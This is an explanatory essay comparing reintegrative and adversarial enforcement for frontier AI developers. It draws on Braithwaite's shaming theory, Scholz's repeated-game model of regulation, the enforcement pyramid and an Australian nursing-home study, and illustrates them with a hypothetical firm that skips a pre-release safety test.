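# Reintegrative or adversarial enforcement for frontier AI developers

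## The two enforcement styles and what they claim

An enforcement style is how a regulator's staff habitually treat firms that break rules, and it can vary even when the rules are the same. The argument over frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, is mostly between two styles. Reintegrative enforcement condemns the violation, treats the firm with respect and returns it to good standing once it has put things right. Adversarial enforcement presumes that regulator and firm have opposed interests and relies on compulsion, litigation and penalties. Advocates of each think their style does more to make companies report risks honestly and spend money on safety. AI regulators have a short record, so most of the evidence comes from older fields such as nursing homes, factories and aviation.

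### One skipped test, two regulators

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has publicly promised that its staff will test every model before release to see whether it can help an amateur break into a power company's network. In March, Larkfield moves a launch up by nine days, and the team skips the test. Seven weeks after the release, an engineer preparing a quarterly summary notices that the test is missing. As far as Larkfield knows, nobody has been harmed. Its head of safety writes to the regulator.

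A reintegrative regulator calls Larkfield the same day and asks it to run the missing test and block the model's network-security features until the results are in. Within a week or so, an official meets with the people who made the decision, including the chief executive. The official tells them plainly that this was more than a paperwork lapse, because Larkfield broke a commitment to the public and sold the product anyway. They then discuss how it happened. Larkfield agrees to launch nothing without the safety team's signature, to publish an account of the lapse and to pay a fine, which the regulator has reduced because the company came forward. Three months later, the official checks whether Larkfield has done the work. If it has, the regulator announces that the matter is closed and treats the company as a firm in good standing. If it has stalled, the regulator moves up to harsher measures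 in what scholars of regulation call an enforcement pyramid.

An adversarial regulator treats the same letter as an admission. It replies with an order to preserve every document about the launch, and from then on the two sides communicate through lawyers. Investigators demand emails and chat logs, question the engineer and the head of safety under oath, and look for other launches with the same gap. The agency names Larkfield in a press release, files a complaint and asks for the largest penalty the statute allows. Larkfield's lawyers dispute that the published promise bound the company. After a year or two, the parties settle or a judge decides the case.

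The adversarial regulator's approach is also reasonable. If a vice president told the team in a chat message to skip the test and keep quiet about it, investigators will probably find that message. The official at the meeting, who heard only that a date had slipped, may never learn of it.

### Reintegrative shaming

The reintegrative approach comes from the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, who set it out in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989). According to Harris in *Shame in regulatory settings*, Braithwaite uses "shaming" to mean any social expression of disapproval that is meant to cause, or does cause, remorse in the offender or condemnation by others who hear of it. This covers far more than public humiliation. A parent shames a child in this sense by quietly explaining who the child has hurt.

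Harris describes shaming as stigmatizing when disapproval falls on the person as well as the act, the person is not treated with respect, no ceremony ends their deviant status, and that status comes to define them. Reintegrative shaming does the opposite in each respect. In *Shame and pride management*, Braithwaite says it lets people continue to believe that they are good people who have done a bad act, and it follows the ritual of disapproval with a ritual of reintegration. In Larkfield's case, the regulator's closing announcement is the ritual of reintegration, which the procedure needs in addition to the respectful meeting.

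Braithwaite proposed two reasons why reintegrative shaming should reduce offending. People fear losing the respect of those they value, and disapproval teaches them what is wrong. He gives more weight to the teaching. In *Shame and Modernity*, Braithwaite (1993) observes that most people never weigh the prison term for murder because murder never occurs to them as a way to solve a problem. Stigma undermines this teaching by pushing outcasts toward subcultures where such crimes become thinkable again. The corporate version would be a circle of executives who admire defiance of the regulator.

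In 2001, Eliza Ahmed and colleagues revised the role of shame in the theory. The original version implied that reintegrative shaming works by making offenders feel more shame. On the revised account, which Harris describes, it helps them admit the shame and get rid of it, whereas stigmatized offenders tend to deny responsibility and turn the feeling into anger at others. This difference matters to a regulator that wants confessions. By its own terms, the theory also holds only so far as people agree that the act is wrong. An engineer who thinks the skipped test was pointless, for example, will see the official's disapproval as needless meddling.

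Disapproval also has little force unless the offender needs something from the people who disapprove. Braithwaite's term for this is interdependency. In the 1989 book, the chapter *Social conditions conducive to reintegrative shaming* (1989) pairs it with communitarianism as the basic conditions for the process, and *Summary of the theory* (1989) explains that interdependency is a trait of individuals and communitarianism a trait of societies. The 1993 article illustrates the point with the sociologist Norbert Elias's history of manners. Courtiers depended on one another's favor and learned to dread one another's disapproval, yet felt little shame in front of servants. As commerce made the upper classes depend on workers and customers, the upper classes began to feel shame in front of them too, although Braithwaite thinks Elias overstated how far this went.

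By the same reasoning, Larkfield's executives may care little about an official they have never met and a good deal about the researchers they hope to hire. Makkai and Braithwaite's nursing home study, *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), found no effect of reintegrative shaming where the home and its inspectors had no tie. A regulator that wants to work this way therefore has to build that tie first, which probably means repeated visits by staff who stay in their jobs.

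Tests of the theory on individuals support it unevenly. *Reintegrative Shaming, Shame, and Criminal Justice* (Harris 2006) reviews several. In one telephone survey, adults who had experienced more stigmatizing shaming over their lives thought they were more likely to offend, as the theory predicts, but those who had experienced more reintegrative shaming did not think they were less likely to. In a study of juveniles, reintegration predicted less delinquency, but the effect vanished once the researcher accounted for how close parent and child were. In these surveys, the evidence that stigma does harm is somewhat stronger than the evidence that reintegration helps.

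Yadin (2019), in *Regulatory Shaming*, argues that companies do not suffer psychological injury as people do, so publicity is a mild tool compared with prosecution. Braithwaite once held a related view. In *The family model of the criminal process* (1989), he recalls earlier work arguing that worries about stigma do not readily apply to corporate offenders, who tend to see themselves as "unfairly maligned pillars of respectability". But his 1989 theory covers business offenders along with everyone else, and it grew out of research on them, according to *Reintegrative shaming and white collar crime* (1989).

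There are two reasons to doubt the earlier view, which implies that a regulator loses nothing by stigmatizing a company. First, clients and investors may desert a disgraced firm, as van Erp points out in *Shaming and Compliance*, and leave it without the money to fix what was wrong. Second, a company's reports come from people. Larkfield's head of safety, who will decide whether to write the next letter, can feel humiliated even if the company cannot.

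### Four styles that people confuse

Much of the quarrel over "soft" and "tough" regulators runs four different styles together.

| Style | What staff say about the violation | How they treat the firm | How the matter ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | Little; they overlook or excuse it | As well-meaning | It lapses |
| Reintegrative | It was wrong | As a sound firm that did a wrong thing | The firm repairs the wrong and regains good standing |
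| Stigmatizing | It shows what kind of company this is | As a bad firm | The label stays |
| Adversarial | It broke a rule, and they will prove it | As an opposing party | Settlement or judgment |

Critics who call reintegrative enforcement weak often mistake it for tolerance. The two feel alike in a meeting because the official is courteous in both, but a tolerant official would have told Larkfield that launches are hectic and these things happen. Braithwaite's chapter *Shaming and the good society* (1989) rejects both "cold and punitive" and "warm and permissive" control. It recommends control that is "warm and firm", and one of its examples is regulators dealing with business executives.

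Stigmatizing and adversarial enforcement often go together, but either can occur without the other. An inspector can treat a company's staff with contempt without filing a charge, and a government lawyer can sue over an unpaid duty, win, and collect the money without commenting on anyone's character.

A reintegrative regulator may therefore impose fines. A fine is shaming, in Harris's sense, to the extent that it expresses disapproval of what the offender did. Whether it stigmatizes depends on whether officials explain it as a penalty for a particular act and whether they close the matter once the offender has paid and made repairs. But Braithwaite wanted firmness to come from disapproval in all but extreme situations, so a regulator should seldom rely mainly on the financial loss.

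There is experimental evidence that a formal process need not stigmatize people more than an informal one. In Canberra, researchers randomly assigned 900 drivers either to court or to a conference, a meeting about the harm done and how to repair it. Police had caught all of them well over the alcohol limit, and all had admitted it. Harris analyzed interviews with 720 of the drivers. Those who went to conferences found the experience more reintegrative, as its designers had hoped, but no less stigmatizing than the others found court. A friendly format therefore does not guarantee less stigma. These drivers were individuals with one modest offense each, and a company facing a nationally reported lawsuit is in a different position.

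### Adversarial legalism

The standard account of the adversarial style is *Adversarial Legalism* (2001), by the American scholar Robert Kagan. It compares the United States with other rich democracies and finds that Americans turn more often to legal threats and lawsuits, and that they have more complicated and prescriptive laws, costlier adjudication and heavier penalties. In *Regulation in a Litigious State*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kagan explains that adversarial legalism means making policy, implementing it and settling disputes through legal contests dominated by the parties and their lawyers. A review essay, *American Adversarialism*, identifies two features of the style: formal legal contestation, in which opponents readily invoke rights, duties and procedural requirements, and litigant activism, in which the parties drive the case.

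According to The Regulatory Review's *Kagan the Explorer* (2013), the parties contest how a rule applies to the facts, whether the rule is just and whether the process for deciding is fair. Larkfield's argument that its published promise never bound it is typical of these disputes.

In the same essay, Kagan credits adversarial legalism with reforming barbarous prisons and forcing the institutions behind asbestos and tobacco to reveal secrets, which courteous meetings seem unlikely to have achieved. But Kagan also found that its cost and unpredictability often alienate citizens from the law. This account applies only partly to enforcement styles, because it describes a whole legal system and an enforcement style belongs to one agency's staff. One part that does apply is that, in such a system, injured customers and competitors can also force a company to disclose information, by suing it.

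### What each side predicts

The claim that reintegrative enforcement leads to more reports extends Braithwaite's theory, which is about offending. Roughly, the argument is that staff can risk admitting a failure, first to their managers and then to the regulator, if they expect condemnation of the act and a way back. If they expect the company to be stigmatized, they will keep the failure to themselves or take it to the lawyers, who will advise everyone to write less down. On this view, voluntary reports should fall across the whole industry after a harsh and well-publicized case, while the failures continue.

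Supporters of adversarial enforcement answer that companies volunteer only what does them little harm. A friendly regulator will hear about many small lapses but not the one that could end the product, because no promise of respectful treatment outweighs a loss that large. They argue that the secrets that matter come out through subpoenas, sworn testimony and lawsuits. If this is right, the most serious facts in the older cases should have surfaced under compulsion, and voluntary schemes should collect many reports but miss facts of that kind.

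The two sides disagree about what motivates companies to spend on safety. Van Erp contrasts financial penalties, which lead offenders to weigh costs and benefits, with shaming, which appeals to their conscience. Advocates of reintegrative enforcement claim that executives who accept that they did wrong will spend more on safety than the rules require, and will put the money they would have spent on defense into repairs. Advocates of adversarial enforcement claim that companies spend on safety when skimping would cost them more, and that firms the regulator has never visited will learn this from one large penalty against another company.

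Each claim has a known weak point. The adversarial approach depends on detection. *Why and how does shaming work?*, another chapter of the 1989 book, draws on research that shows reasonable support for a link between the certainty of punishment and less offending, but little for a link with its severity. A regulator that relies on penalties therefore needs to catch violations reliably, which is harder if its harshness discourages reporting. Exposure that gives offenders no way back into good standing also has limits. In Slovenia, the threat of publishing tax debtors' names worked much better than publishing them. Taxpayers cut their debts by 8.5 percent between the announcement and the first list, but 96 percent of the businesses on that list were still there on the second.

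The danger of the reintegrative style is pretense. Van Erp notes that firms can act to improve their image without truly changing what they do. Larkfield could express remorse at a meeting, publish a polished account and still put its launch schedule first. In *Comparing Assumptions Underlying Regulatory Inspection Strategies*, Mascini (2016) concludes that rival strategies rest on different assumptions about why firms comply, and that the useful question is which contexts suit each. That is probably right, but it gives a regulator little help until someone determines which context AI developers are in.

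### Why reports and safety need separate measures

The number of reports an enforcement style produces isn't enough to judge it by, because that number is the product of three others: how many failures occur, what share of them the company detects, and what share of those it reports.

Suppose Larkfield, an AI developer, has 40 safety failures in a year, detects half of them and reports a quarter of those it detects. The regulator receives 5 reports. The next year it receives 12. Larkfield may have improved, with failures down to 20, better monitoring catching 16 of them, and staff reporting three in four of those. Or its detection and reporting rates may be unchanged while failures have climbed to 96, of which it detects 48 and reports 12. The regulator can't distinguish these cases from the number of reports alone. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous, since the models may be safer or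 employees may be reporting less.

A test of either style needs a count of failures that doesn't depend on what the company chooses to report. In older industries, that might be a count of injuries, pollution readings or crashes. Spending needs a separate measure, and it is only a proxy for safety, because a firm can hire a large compliance department without changing anything about its launches. A style may also do well on candor and badly on safety, or the reverse. Generous treatment could produce many candid reports from companies that feel no pressure to fix anything, and heavy penalties could make firms both safer and more secretive.

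### Who can enforce anything today

The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's duties on makers of general-purpose models. In the United States, state attorneys general can sue under state law, and the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, which may include breaking a public safety promise. All of them can demand documents, but they have to know what to ask for. Developers run the tests that matter on their own computers, often months before release, and an outsider cannot tell from the finished model which tests the staff ran, on which version, or what they did about the results. If Larkfield's engineer had kept quiet about the gap, none of these offices would have had a reason to investigate.

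## Why firms defect and how a regulator can answer

A developer that knows how little outsiders can see could easily exploit a trusting regulator by defecting, which means accepting a duty, neglecting it and reporting nothing. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, worked out when a firm that cares only about its own costs would resist the temptation to defect. His model leaves out shame and respect, so it shows how far a regulator can safely trust executives who feel no remorse.

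### The enforcement game

Scholz treats enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any one round, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The firm can comply or evade. The regulator can trust the firm, with light inspection and some flexibility about technical rules, or enforce every rule to the letter and press for penalties. Each chooses without knowing what the other has chosen.

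Scholz illustrates the game with two pollution cases he investigated in California. In one district, a firm and its regulator agreed on a change in production that cut emissions further than the scrubber the law called for, at much lower cost. In another, legal battles delayed a firm's modernization for several years, and the firm installed the smallest legal scrubber and ran it as little as it could. He put the yearly cost at about $2 million for the first firm and $3 million for the second. But the first firm could have saved another $1 million by exaggerating its reductions, and its regulator could have accepted the new process and then demanded the scrubber as well. Both sides worried about this. The firm sent formal letters about its progress, and officials would discuss them only by phone.

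The firm's four payoffs take their names from the standard game. T, the temptation, is what it gets by evading a trusting regulator. R, the reward, is what it gets by complying with a trusting one. P, the punishment, comes from evading a punitive regulator, and S, the sucker's payoff, from complying with a punitive one. The dilemma requires T > R > P > S. Suppose the values are these:

| | Trusting regulator | Punitive regulator |
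|---|---|---|
| Firm evades | T = 5 | P = 1 |
| Firm complies | R = 3 | S = 0 |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm does better by evading, no matter what the regulator does. The regulator is also tempted to defect, because it gets the most pollution control by being strict with a firm that has already complied. Both therefore defect, and the firm gets a payoff of 1 when it could have had 3. Repeated meetings change this because the regulator can punish the firm later for evading.

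### When compliance pays

Scholz assumes that the regulator finds out at the end of each round what the firm did. Larkfield's regulator could not count on that, so let q be the chance that it catches an evasion in the period when it happens. Let d be the weight the firm gives to the next period's payoff compared with this one's, so that a firm with d = 0.8 values a dollar next period at 80 cents today. Suppose the regulator trusts the firm until it catches an evasion, and then treats the firm punitively in every later period.

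A firm under permanent punitive treatment will keep evading, because P is more than S. One evasion therefore brings a gain of T − R now and, with probability q, a loss of R − P in every later period. The loss in the next period counts for d, the one after that for d², and so on, and d + d² + d³ + … adds up to d/(1 − d). Compliance pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × (R − P) × d/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

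Solving for q gives the threshold:

q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − P))

With the payoffs in the table, a firm gains 2 by cheating. At d = 0.8, the loss from being caught is worth 2 × 0.8/0.2 = 8, so the regulator has to catch at least a quarter of evasions (2/8 = 0.25). At d = 0.6, the loss is worth only 3, and the regulator has to catch two-thirds of them (2/3 = 0.67). At d = 0.5 it has to catch every one, and below that no amount of detection is enough. If the firm also pays an immediate fine of 1 when caught, the loss at d = 0.6 rises from 3 to 4, and the regulator has to catch only half of evasions.

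However, permanent punishment discourages firms from reporting their own lapses. Suppose Larkfield skipped its test by accident and is deciding whether to tell the regulator, which would make detection certain. If the regulator treats a confessed lapse exactly like one it discovers, a selfish Larkfield with d = 0.8 loses 8 by reporting. If q is 0.25, it loses only 2 on average by keeping quiet. It will report only if the regulator is more lenient with firms that come forward, for instance by reducing the penalty.

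### What forgiveness costs

Scholz recommends a gentler strategy, tit for tat. The regulator begins by trusting the firm, answers an evasion with punitive treatment in the next round, and trusts the firm again once it complies. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had found that this rule did well against a wide range of others in computer tournaments. It is also simple enough for a firm to recognize.

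But forgiveness weakens the deterrent. To regain the regulator's trust, the firm has to comply for one round under punitive treatment, which gives it S instead of R, a loss of 3. At d = 0.8 that loss is worth 2.4, so the regulator has to catch 83 percent of evasions to outweigh the gain of 2, compared with 25 percent when punishment is permanent. At d = 0.6 the loss is worth 1.8, and cheating pays even if the regulator catches everything. (These figures assume that the regulator watches closely enough in the punitive round to know whether the firm has complied.)

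A regulator that wants to forgive quickly must therefore detect violations more often or impose larger fines. In this example, it could keep the threshold at 25 percent by adding an immediate fine of 5.6, which is more than the firm makes from a round of successful cheating.

Scholz also considers permanent denial of trust, which he calls a trigger strategy. He grants that it would discourage much minor cheating, but objects that a firm already on the blacklist has no reason to reform. Stigmatizing enforcement has the same defect, since the label stays whatever the firm does next.

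### What makes cheating more attractive

Anything that widens the gap between T and R makes evasion more tempting. Trust can do this, because a regulator that trusts a firm may inspect it less and so miss more violations. Many inspectors at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration told researchers about at least one firm that had duped them after they came to trust it. Lenient courts, lax prosecutors and the hope of political help also add to the temptation, as does an AI developer's chance to launch ahead of a rival.

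Stricter standards also widen the gap by making compliance more expensive. In one of Scholz's examples, adding $150 to a compliance cost of $9,400 raised the lowest d at which a firm would cooperate from 0.67 to 0.92. He also points out that heavier penalties encourage cooperation only if they fall harder on firms that don't try to comply than on firms that do.

Scholz estimated d, the weight a firm gives the next round relative to the current one, at 0.8, based on a corporate cost of capital that was then about 20 percent. A firm near bankruptcy has a much lower d because it may not survive to the next round. Firms also have less reason to cooperate now if they expect penalties to weaken or inspections to become less frequent. Scholz cites figures showing that the federal workplace safety agency had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while California's milk and dairy division had one for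 every 63.

Slow detection has much the same effect as impatience. If the regulator needs two years instead of one to learn what a firm did, Scholz reckons that d falls from 0.8 to 0.64. Under permanent punishment, the regulator would then have to catch 56 percent of evasions instead of 25 percent.

### The enforcement pyramid

Scholz's regulator has only two options. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed a series of steps. Under responsive regulation, officials start with persuasion, escalate when a firm does not respond and ease off when it does. Ayres and Braithwaite draw the steps as an enforcement pyramid, which is wide at the base because most cases should end there. In their example, officials first try to persuade the firm, then send a warning letter, impose civil penalties, prosecute, suspend the firm's license and finally revoke it.

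Regulators have several reasons to start with persuasion, even though some firms will take advantage of it. Persuasion takes less time and money than prosecution, and a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment also tends to make firms look for loopholes that satisfy the wording of the rules, and officials respond by writing more rules. Persuasion is especially useful where technology changes faster than officials can update the rules, as it does in AI. Many managers also comply because they think it is right. Braithwaite's interviews in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes convinced him that treating such people as cheats insults them and makes them less willing to regulate themselves.

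Persuasion also helps regulators get information. Coal mine safety directors would take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and suggest that the inspector insist on it. Inspectors who acted like tough law enforcers were told little. But Ayres and Braithwaite think informants talk partly because they fear punishment and expect to be spared if they cooperate. An agency that never punished anyone would also lose this source of information.

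The threat of punishment therefore has to be believable. Chester Bowles estimated from his experience with American price controls in the Second World War that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably comply, but only if the threat to the 5 percent was convincing.

Firms may not believe that a regulator will use a very severe sanction. A regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and broadcasters know that. The pyramid therefore needs middle steps that officials can use without a political outcry. Ayres and Braithwaite also want the top step to be severe, because they think great power in the background lets officials be gentle in practice. They cite a study of 96 Australian regulators, which found a group that had enormous powers, such as stopping production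 on oil rigs, but hardly ever used them. But the study could not measure whether these agencies got better results, and an agency that never uses its powers may simply be tolerant. Shimshack and Ward (2005) offer firmer evidence that firms watch what happens to others. They found that when a regulator fined one plant, other plants under the same regulator responded nearly as strongly as the fined plant.

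Ayres and Braithwaite describe a second pyramid for whole industries. It starts with self-regulation. If that fails, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the regulator approves them and can punish breaches. The next two levels are ordinary government rules, with punishment at officials' discretion on the lower level and automatic on the higher one. If the regulator had ratified Larkfield's promise to test every model, the promise would be enforced self-regulation, and Larkfield's lawyers could not argue that it never bound the company.

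### How a firm earns forgiveness

When a firm puts things right, officials move back down the pyramid and treat it as if it had been responsible all along. Ayres and Braithwaite adapt the political theorist Robert Goodin's advice to politicians to forgive but never forget. They treat each inspection or dispute as an episode in which officials escalate until the firm complies. The next episode starts again with persuasion, but officials remember how the firm behaved last time.

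A firm can also shorten its punishment by helping to carry it out. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded Gulf Oil to pay for independent counsel to report publicly on the company's wrongdoing. An AI regulator with few engineers might use the same arrangement to learn who gave the order to skip a test.

Ayres and Braithwaite admit that persuasion will fail with a profit-seeking firm that expects to meet the regulator only once, and that fines cannot move a firm that resists out of sheer resentment. The law has to let officials take away the licenses of such firms.

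### A seat for outsiders

The conditions that foster cooperation also favor regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Officials and managers who meet often can come to trust each other enough to cooperate, but also enough to make corrupt deals. The Australian study found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they oversaw few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back and hired many of those inspectors from that industry. A regulator of frontier AI developers would have few firms to oversee and would probably hire from them.

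In Scholz's pollution example, even a little political support for going easy on the firm might change the outcome. If the agency valued that support as much as 26 tons of pollution control, it would go easy whatever the firm did, and the firm would evade every time.

Agencies usually guard against capture by rotating inspectors or narrowing their discretion, but both damage the relationship that cooperation depends on. Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose tripartism, which makes a public-interest group a full third party to enforcement. The group sees all the information the regulator sees and takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm. It also has the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator, so it can pursue violations that officials ignore. Their simplest case is a workplace where elected union representatives accompany the safety inspector, which is close to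 what most Australian states had recently adopted.

The group can be captured too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups, and rival candidates within each group, to compete for the seat. In *Responsive regulation*, an overview on his website, Braithwaite treats the third party as essential and argues that without it, money will capture and corrupt regulation.

The right to see everything would be hard to grant in AI. Larkfield's test results might show an attacker how to use the model against a power company, and a group without engineers could understand little of them. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that tripartism will not work where the weaker party has no power or information of its own. They propose that the state pay for technical advisers.

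### The compliance trap

*The "Compliance" Trap* (Parker 2006) identifies a political weakness of responsive regulation in Australian cartel enforcement. Penalties alone often fail to make executives committed to the law, because penalties do not address whether executives think the conduct was wrong. A regulator can add a moral judgment to the penalty, and Parker thinks this can succeed. But when there is no political support for treating the offense as morally serious, as with Australia's cartel law, executives are likely to find the judgment unfair or stigmatizing. Their long-term compliance suffers, and big companies lobby to weaken the regulator. Most regulators will then avoid the conflict by enforcing the law softly and ineffectively.

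An adversarial regulator could try to avoid the trap by collecting the fine without passing moral judgment, but it would lose the commitment that the judgment was meant to build. Some evidence also suggests that firm enforcement need not cause resentment. Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen compared Australian businesses' opinions of the competition regulator with their attitudes to compliance and how they managed it. Seeing the regulator as a threat had some effect on how firms managed compliance, and firms that saw it as both strong and fair tended to manage compliance better and have better attitudes to it. The direction of cause is uncertain, because a firm that already takes compliance seriously may think better of the regulator.

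*Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that the odds of escalation succeeding depend on the regulator's ability to align law and morality among the people it regulates. In Larkfield's case, this would mean persuading engineers that skipping a test is wrong before punishing anyone for it.

### Tests of the theory

*Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) set out how to measure responsive regulation, which few researchers had tested as a whole. It separated a version based on tit for tat from one based on restorative justice, the tradition of repairing harm through discussion. The distinction matters because a regulator could match a firm's every move without discussing the harm, or do the reverse. A more basic difficulty is that only a minority of businesses in the study of business opinions saw the Australian regulator as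 responsive, although the study's results on strength and fairness support the theory.

*Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and van Wijk, 2009) used observation, interviews and a survey to examine three assumptions of the theory: that the correct enforcement style for a case can be determined, that inspectors can apply it, and that they can control its unwanted side effects. All three proved problematic. For example, firms perceived more coercion than inspectors intended.

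This finding is a problem for tit for tat, which works only if the firm can tell what the regulator's moves mean. A firm that mistakes persuasion for an attack may retaliate, and the regulator will then see the retaliation as defection.

Defenders can reply that poor execution does not show the policy is wrong. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of the evidence, concludes that frontline officials need written guidance, training or both to handle their wider discretion. Without that support, they risk inconsistency and favoritism. A small team that oversees a handful of AI developers might find consistency easier than a national food inspectorate does, but it would have fewer cases to learn from.

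### When one failure is too many

Under tit for tat, a firm that always evades can exploit the regulator's trust only once, which Scholz counts as a strength. But even one evasion is too many if it puts a model on the market that helps someone shut down a power grid. A regulator that starts with persuasion and escalates gradually may reach serious measures only after the damage is done, and punishment won't undo it.

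The best answer is to separate protecting people from assigning blame. The reintegrative regulator in Larkfield's case asked the company to block the risky features on the day the letter arrived, and dealt with responsibility and penalties later. Braithwaite describes starting low on the pyramid as a presumption, which leaves room to start higher when the danger is great. Some regulators can also act before a product reaches anyone. The Australian agencies with great powers included drug and motor vehicle regulators that could keep a product off the market, and doing so need not imply that the firm is bad.

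Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really responsive regulation*, argue that regulators should respond to how a firm operates and thinks, and to how well the regulatory system is performing, as well as to the firm's attitude. By that standard, a sincere developer that cannot run its tests properly may need a firmer response than its attitude alone would suggest.

But emergency measures can discourage reports. If each letter like Larkfield's leads to an open-ended ban on sales, the next head of safety will hesitate to write one. A restriction that ends when the company finishes the missing test costs the company much less.

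## Inspectors in Australian nursing homes

Scholz's model leaves out shame, and most tests of Braithwaite's theory concern individual offenders. The most direct test on organizations comes from Australian nursing homes. In a 1994 article in *Criminology*, Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite compared what happened to homes after visits from inspectors with different attitudes to violations. Harris wrote in 2006 that the results were probably the strongest support yet for the theory.

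The inspections were fairly new. In the 1980s, a series of scandals revealed residents lying for hours in urine-soaked sheets, some with bedsores the size of a fist. In 1987 the federal government began taking over inspection from the states and set 31 standards covering privacy and freedom of choice as well as health care and fire safety.

### How the study measured style and compliance

A team of two or more inspectors, including at least one nurse, spent an average of 6.5 hours in each home and rated every standard as met, met in part or not met. The team then usually returned to discuss the ratings with managers, who could offer more evidence and often got a rating changed. The ratings added up to a score between 0 and 31. Braithwaite and Makkai's *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991) reported an average score of 26 for 410 homes at their first inspection.

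To measure style, the researchers asked inspectors how they approached the job. They classified the answers by how strongly the inspectors disapproved of violations and by how reintegrative they were toward the homes. They then looked at how each home's score had changed by its next inspection, about two years later. Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007), in *Regulating Aged Care*, give these results from 331 homes:

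| Inspectors' style | Disapproval | Reintegration | Compliance two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reintegrative | High | High | 39 percent better |
| Tolerant | Low | High | Worse, but by less than under stigmatizing inspectors |
| Stigmatizing | High | Low | 39 percent worse |

The 39 percent probably refers to a home's shortfall from full compliance. It can't refer to the whole score, because a 39 percent increase would take a home from 26 to 36 out of 31. The average home was 5 points short, and 39 percent of 5 is about 2 points, which fits the scale of the graph in the book. On that reading, homes under reintegrative and stigmatizing inspectors ended up about 4 points apart, which is the difference between failing four standards and meeting them.

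One of the journal's referees wondered whether a single inspection could matter so much. The researchers replied that, in their fieldwork, they had found that an inspection can set off months of staff meetings and soul-searching. They also pointed to American homes that tied residents to beds and chairs. Inspectors had complained about the practice for years. When they began telling managers plainly that it was unacceptable, the use of restraints fell by much more than 39 percent within a year. This shows that confrontation can work quickly, but not that respect made the difference.

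Respectful confrontation worked best when inspectors already knew the director of nursing, who runs an Australian home. This fits what Braithwaite says about interdependency. Braithwaite and colleagues conclude that constantly rotating inspectors is a mistake. They suggest pairing an inspector who knows the home with one who doesn't, which keeps the relationship and adds a fresh perspective. This might also ease the worry about capture that leads agencies to rotate staff.

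### Doubts about the comparison

Nobody assigned inspectors to homes at random, so the homes that got reintegrative inspectors may have been improving anyway. There is some reason to suspect this, because Braithwaite (1994), in *Trust and Compliance*, found that inspectors showed more distrust toward homes at risk of slipping into poor care. If inspectors are harsh because a home is getting worse, harshness will be correlated with decline even when it does no damage. The 1994 study partly avoids this problem because it measured inspectors' general attitudes rather than how they treated a particular home. But the survey of inspectors finished in 1992, when most of the second inspections were probably over, so what inspectors had seen could have influenced their answers.

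Another problem is that the same inspectorate both applied the treatment and scored the results. An inspector who believes in encouragement may be quicker to see improvement. The researchers could partly answer this because they had sent their own nurses to 50 homes to rate the standards independently on the same day as the official team. The two sets of ratings had reliability coefficients between 0.93 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. Large errors are therefore unlikely, but small ones are possible, since a team that scored every home a point too high would still put the homes in the right order. Small errors matter here because the suspected effect is only about two points in each direction.

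The homes were also small, with about 40 employees on average. Most had no middle managers, and 76 percent of directors agreed that they had the final say on most important decisions. An inspector who persuaded the director had therefore usually persuaded the person who could change how the staff worked. In a large company, the manager who meets the inspector may not have that power.

The study measured compliance, not candor, but the project did produce one small piece of evidence on candor. After the first inspections, interviewers asked the 410 directors what they thought the correct ratings were. In 55 of the resulting 12,710 ratings, the director rated the home lower than the inspectors had, because of something the inspectors had missed. The directors were talking to researchers, who could not punish them, and the study could not count the failures they kept to themselves.

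### What directors expected to happen to them

Adversarial enforcement assumes that managers comply when they expect violations to leave them worse off. Braithwaite and Makkai tested this in the same 410 homes. The federal government had three sanctions: it could stop paying for new residents, withhold the annual increase in a home's funding, or cut off all funding. State governments could also prosecute a home or withdraw its license. Interviewers asked each director how likely the authorities were to discover that a home was persistently failing six standards, how likely each sanction would then be, and how bad it would be.

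Directors rated the severity of each sanction by comparing it with a freeze on funding for new residents. The median director thought that losing all funding would be 5 times as bad as the freeze, losing the license 8 times as bad, and a prosecution with a $2,000 fine half as bad. The researchers then multiplied the chance of detection, the chance of the sanction and its severity, and added up the results for all five sanctions. For example, a director who gave the average answers would put the chance of detection at 76 percent and the chance of then losing all funding at 42 percent. With a severity of 5, losing all funding would add 0.76 × 0.42 × 5, or about 1.6, to the total.

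Neither this total nor the perceived likelihood or severity of the sanctions predicted compliance. There was partial support for the perceived chance of detection as a predictor. The researchers looked for groups in which fear of sanctions might matter more, such as owners, managers of for-profit homes, unemotional managers and people with little belief in the law, but found no significant differences. Sanctions were no better at predicting compliance where compliance cost little. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) again found partial support for the certainty of detection in *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, a follow-up with data collected over time.

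In the enforcement game, the chance of being caught matters because it is multiplied by the penalty. These directors seem to have responded to the chance of being caught, if to anything, with little regard for the penalty. That fits Braithwaite's view that people dread exposure itself. It also supports funding inspectors before lawyers.

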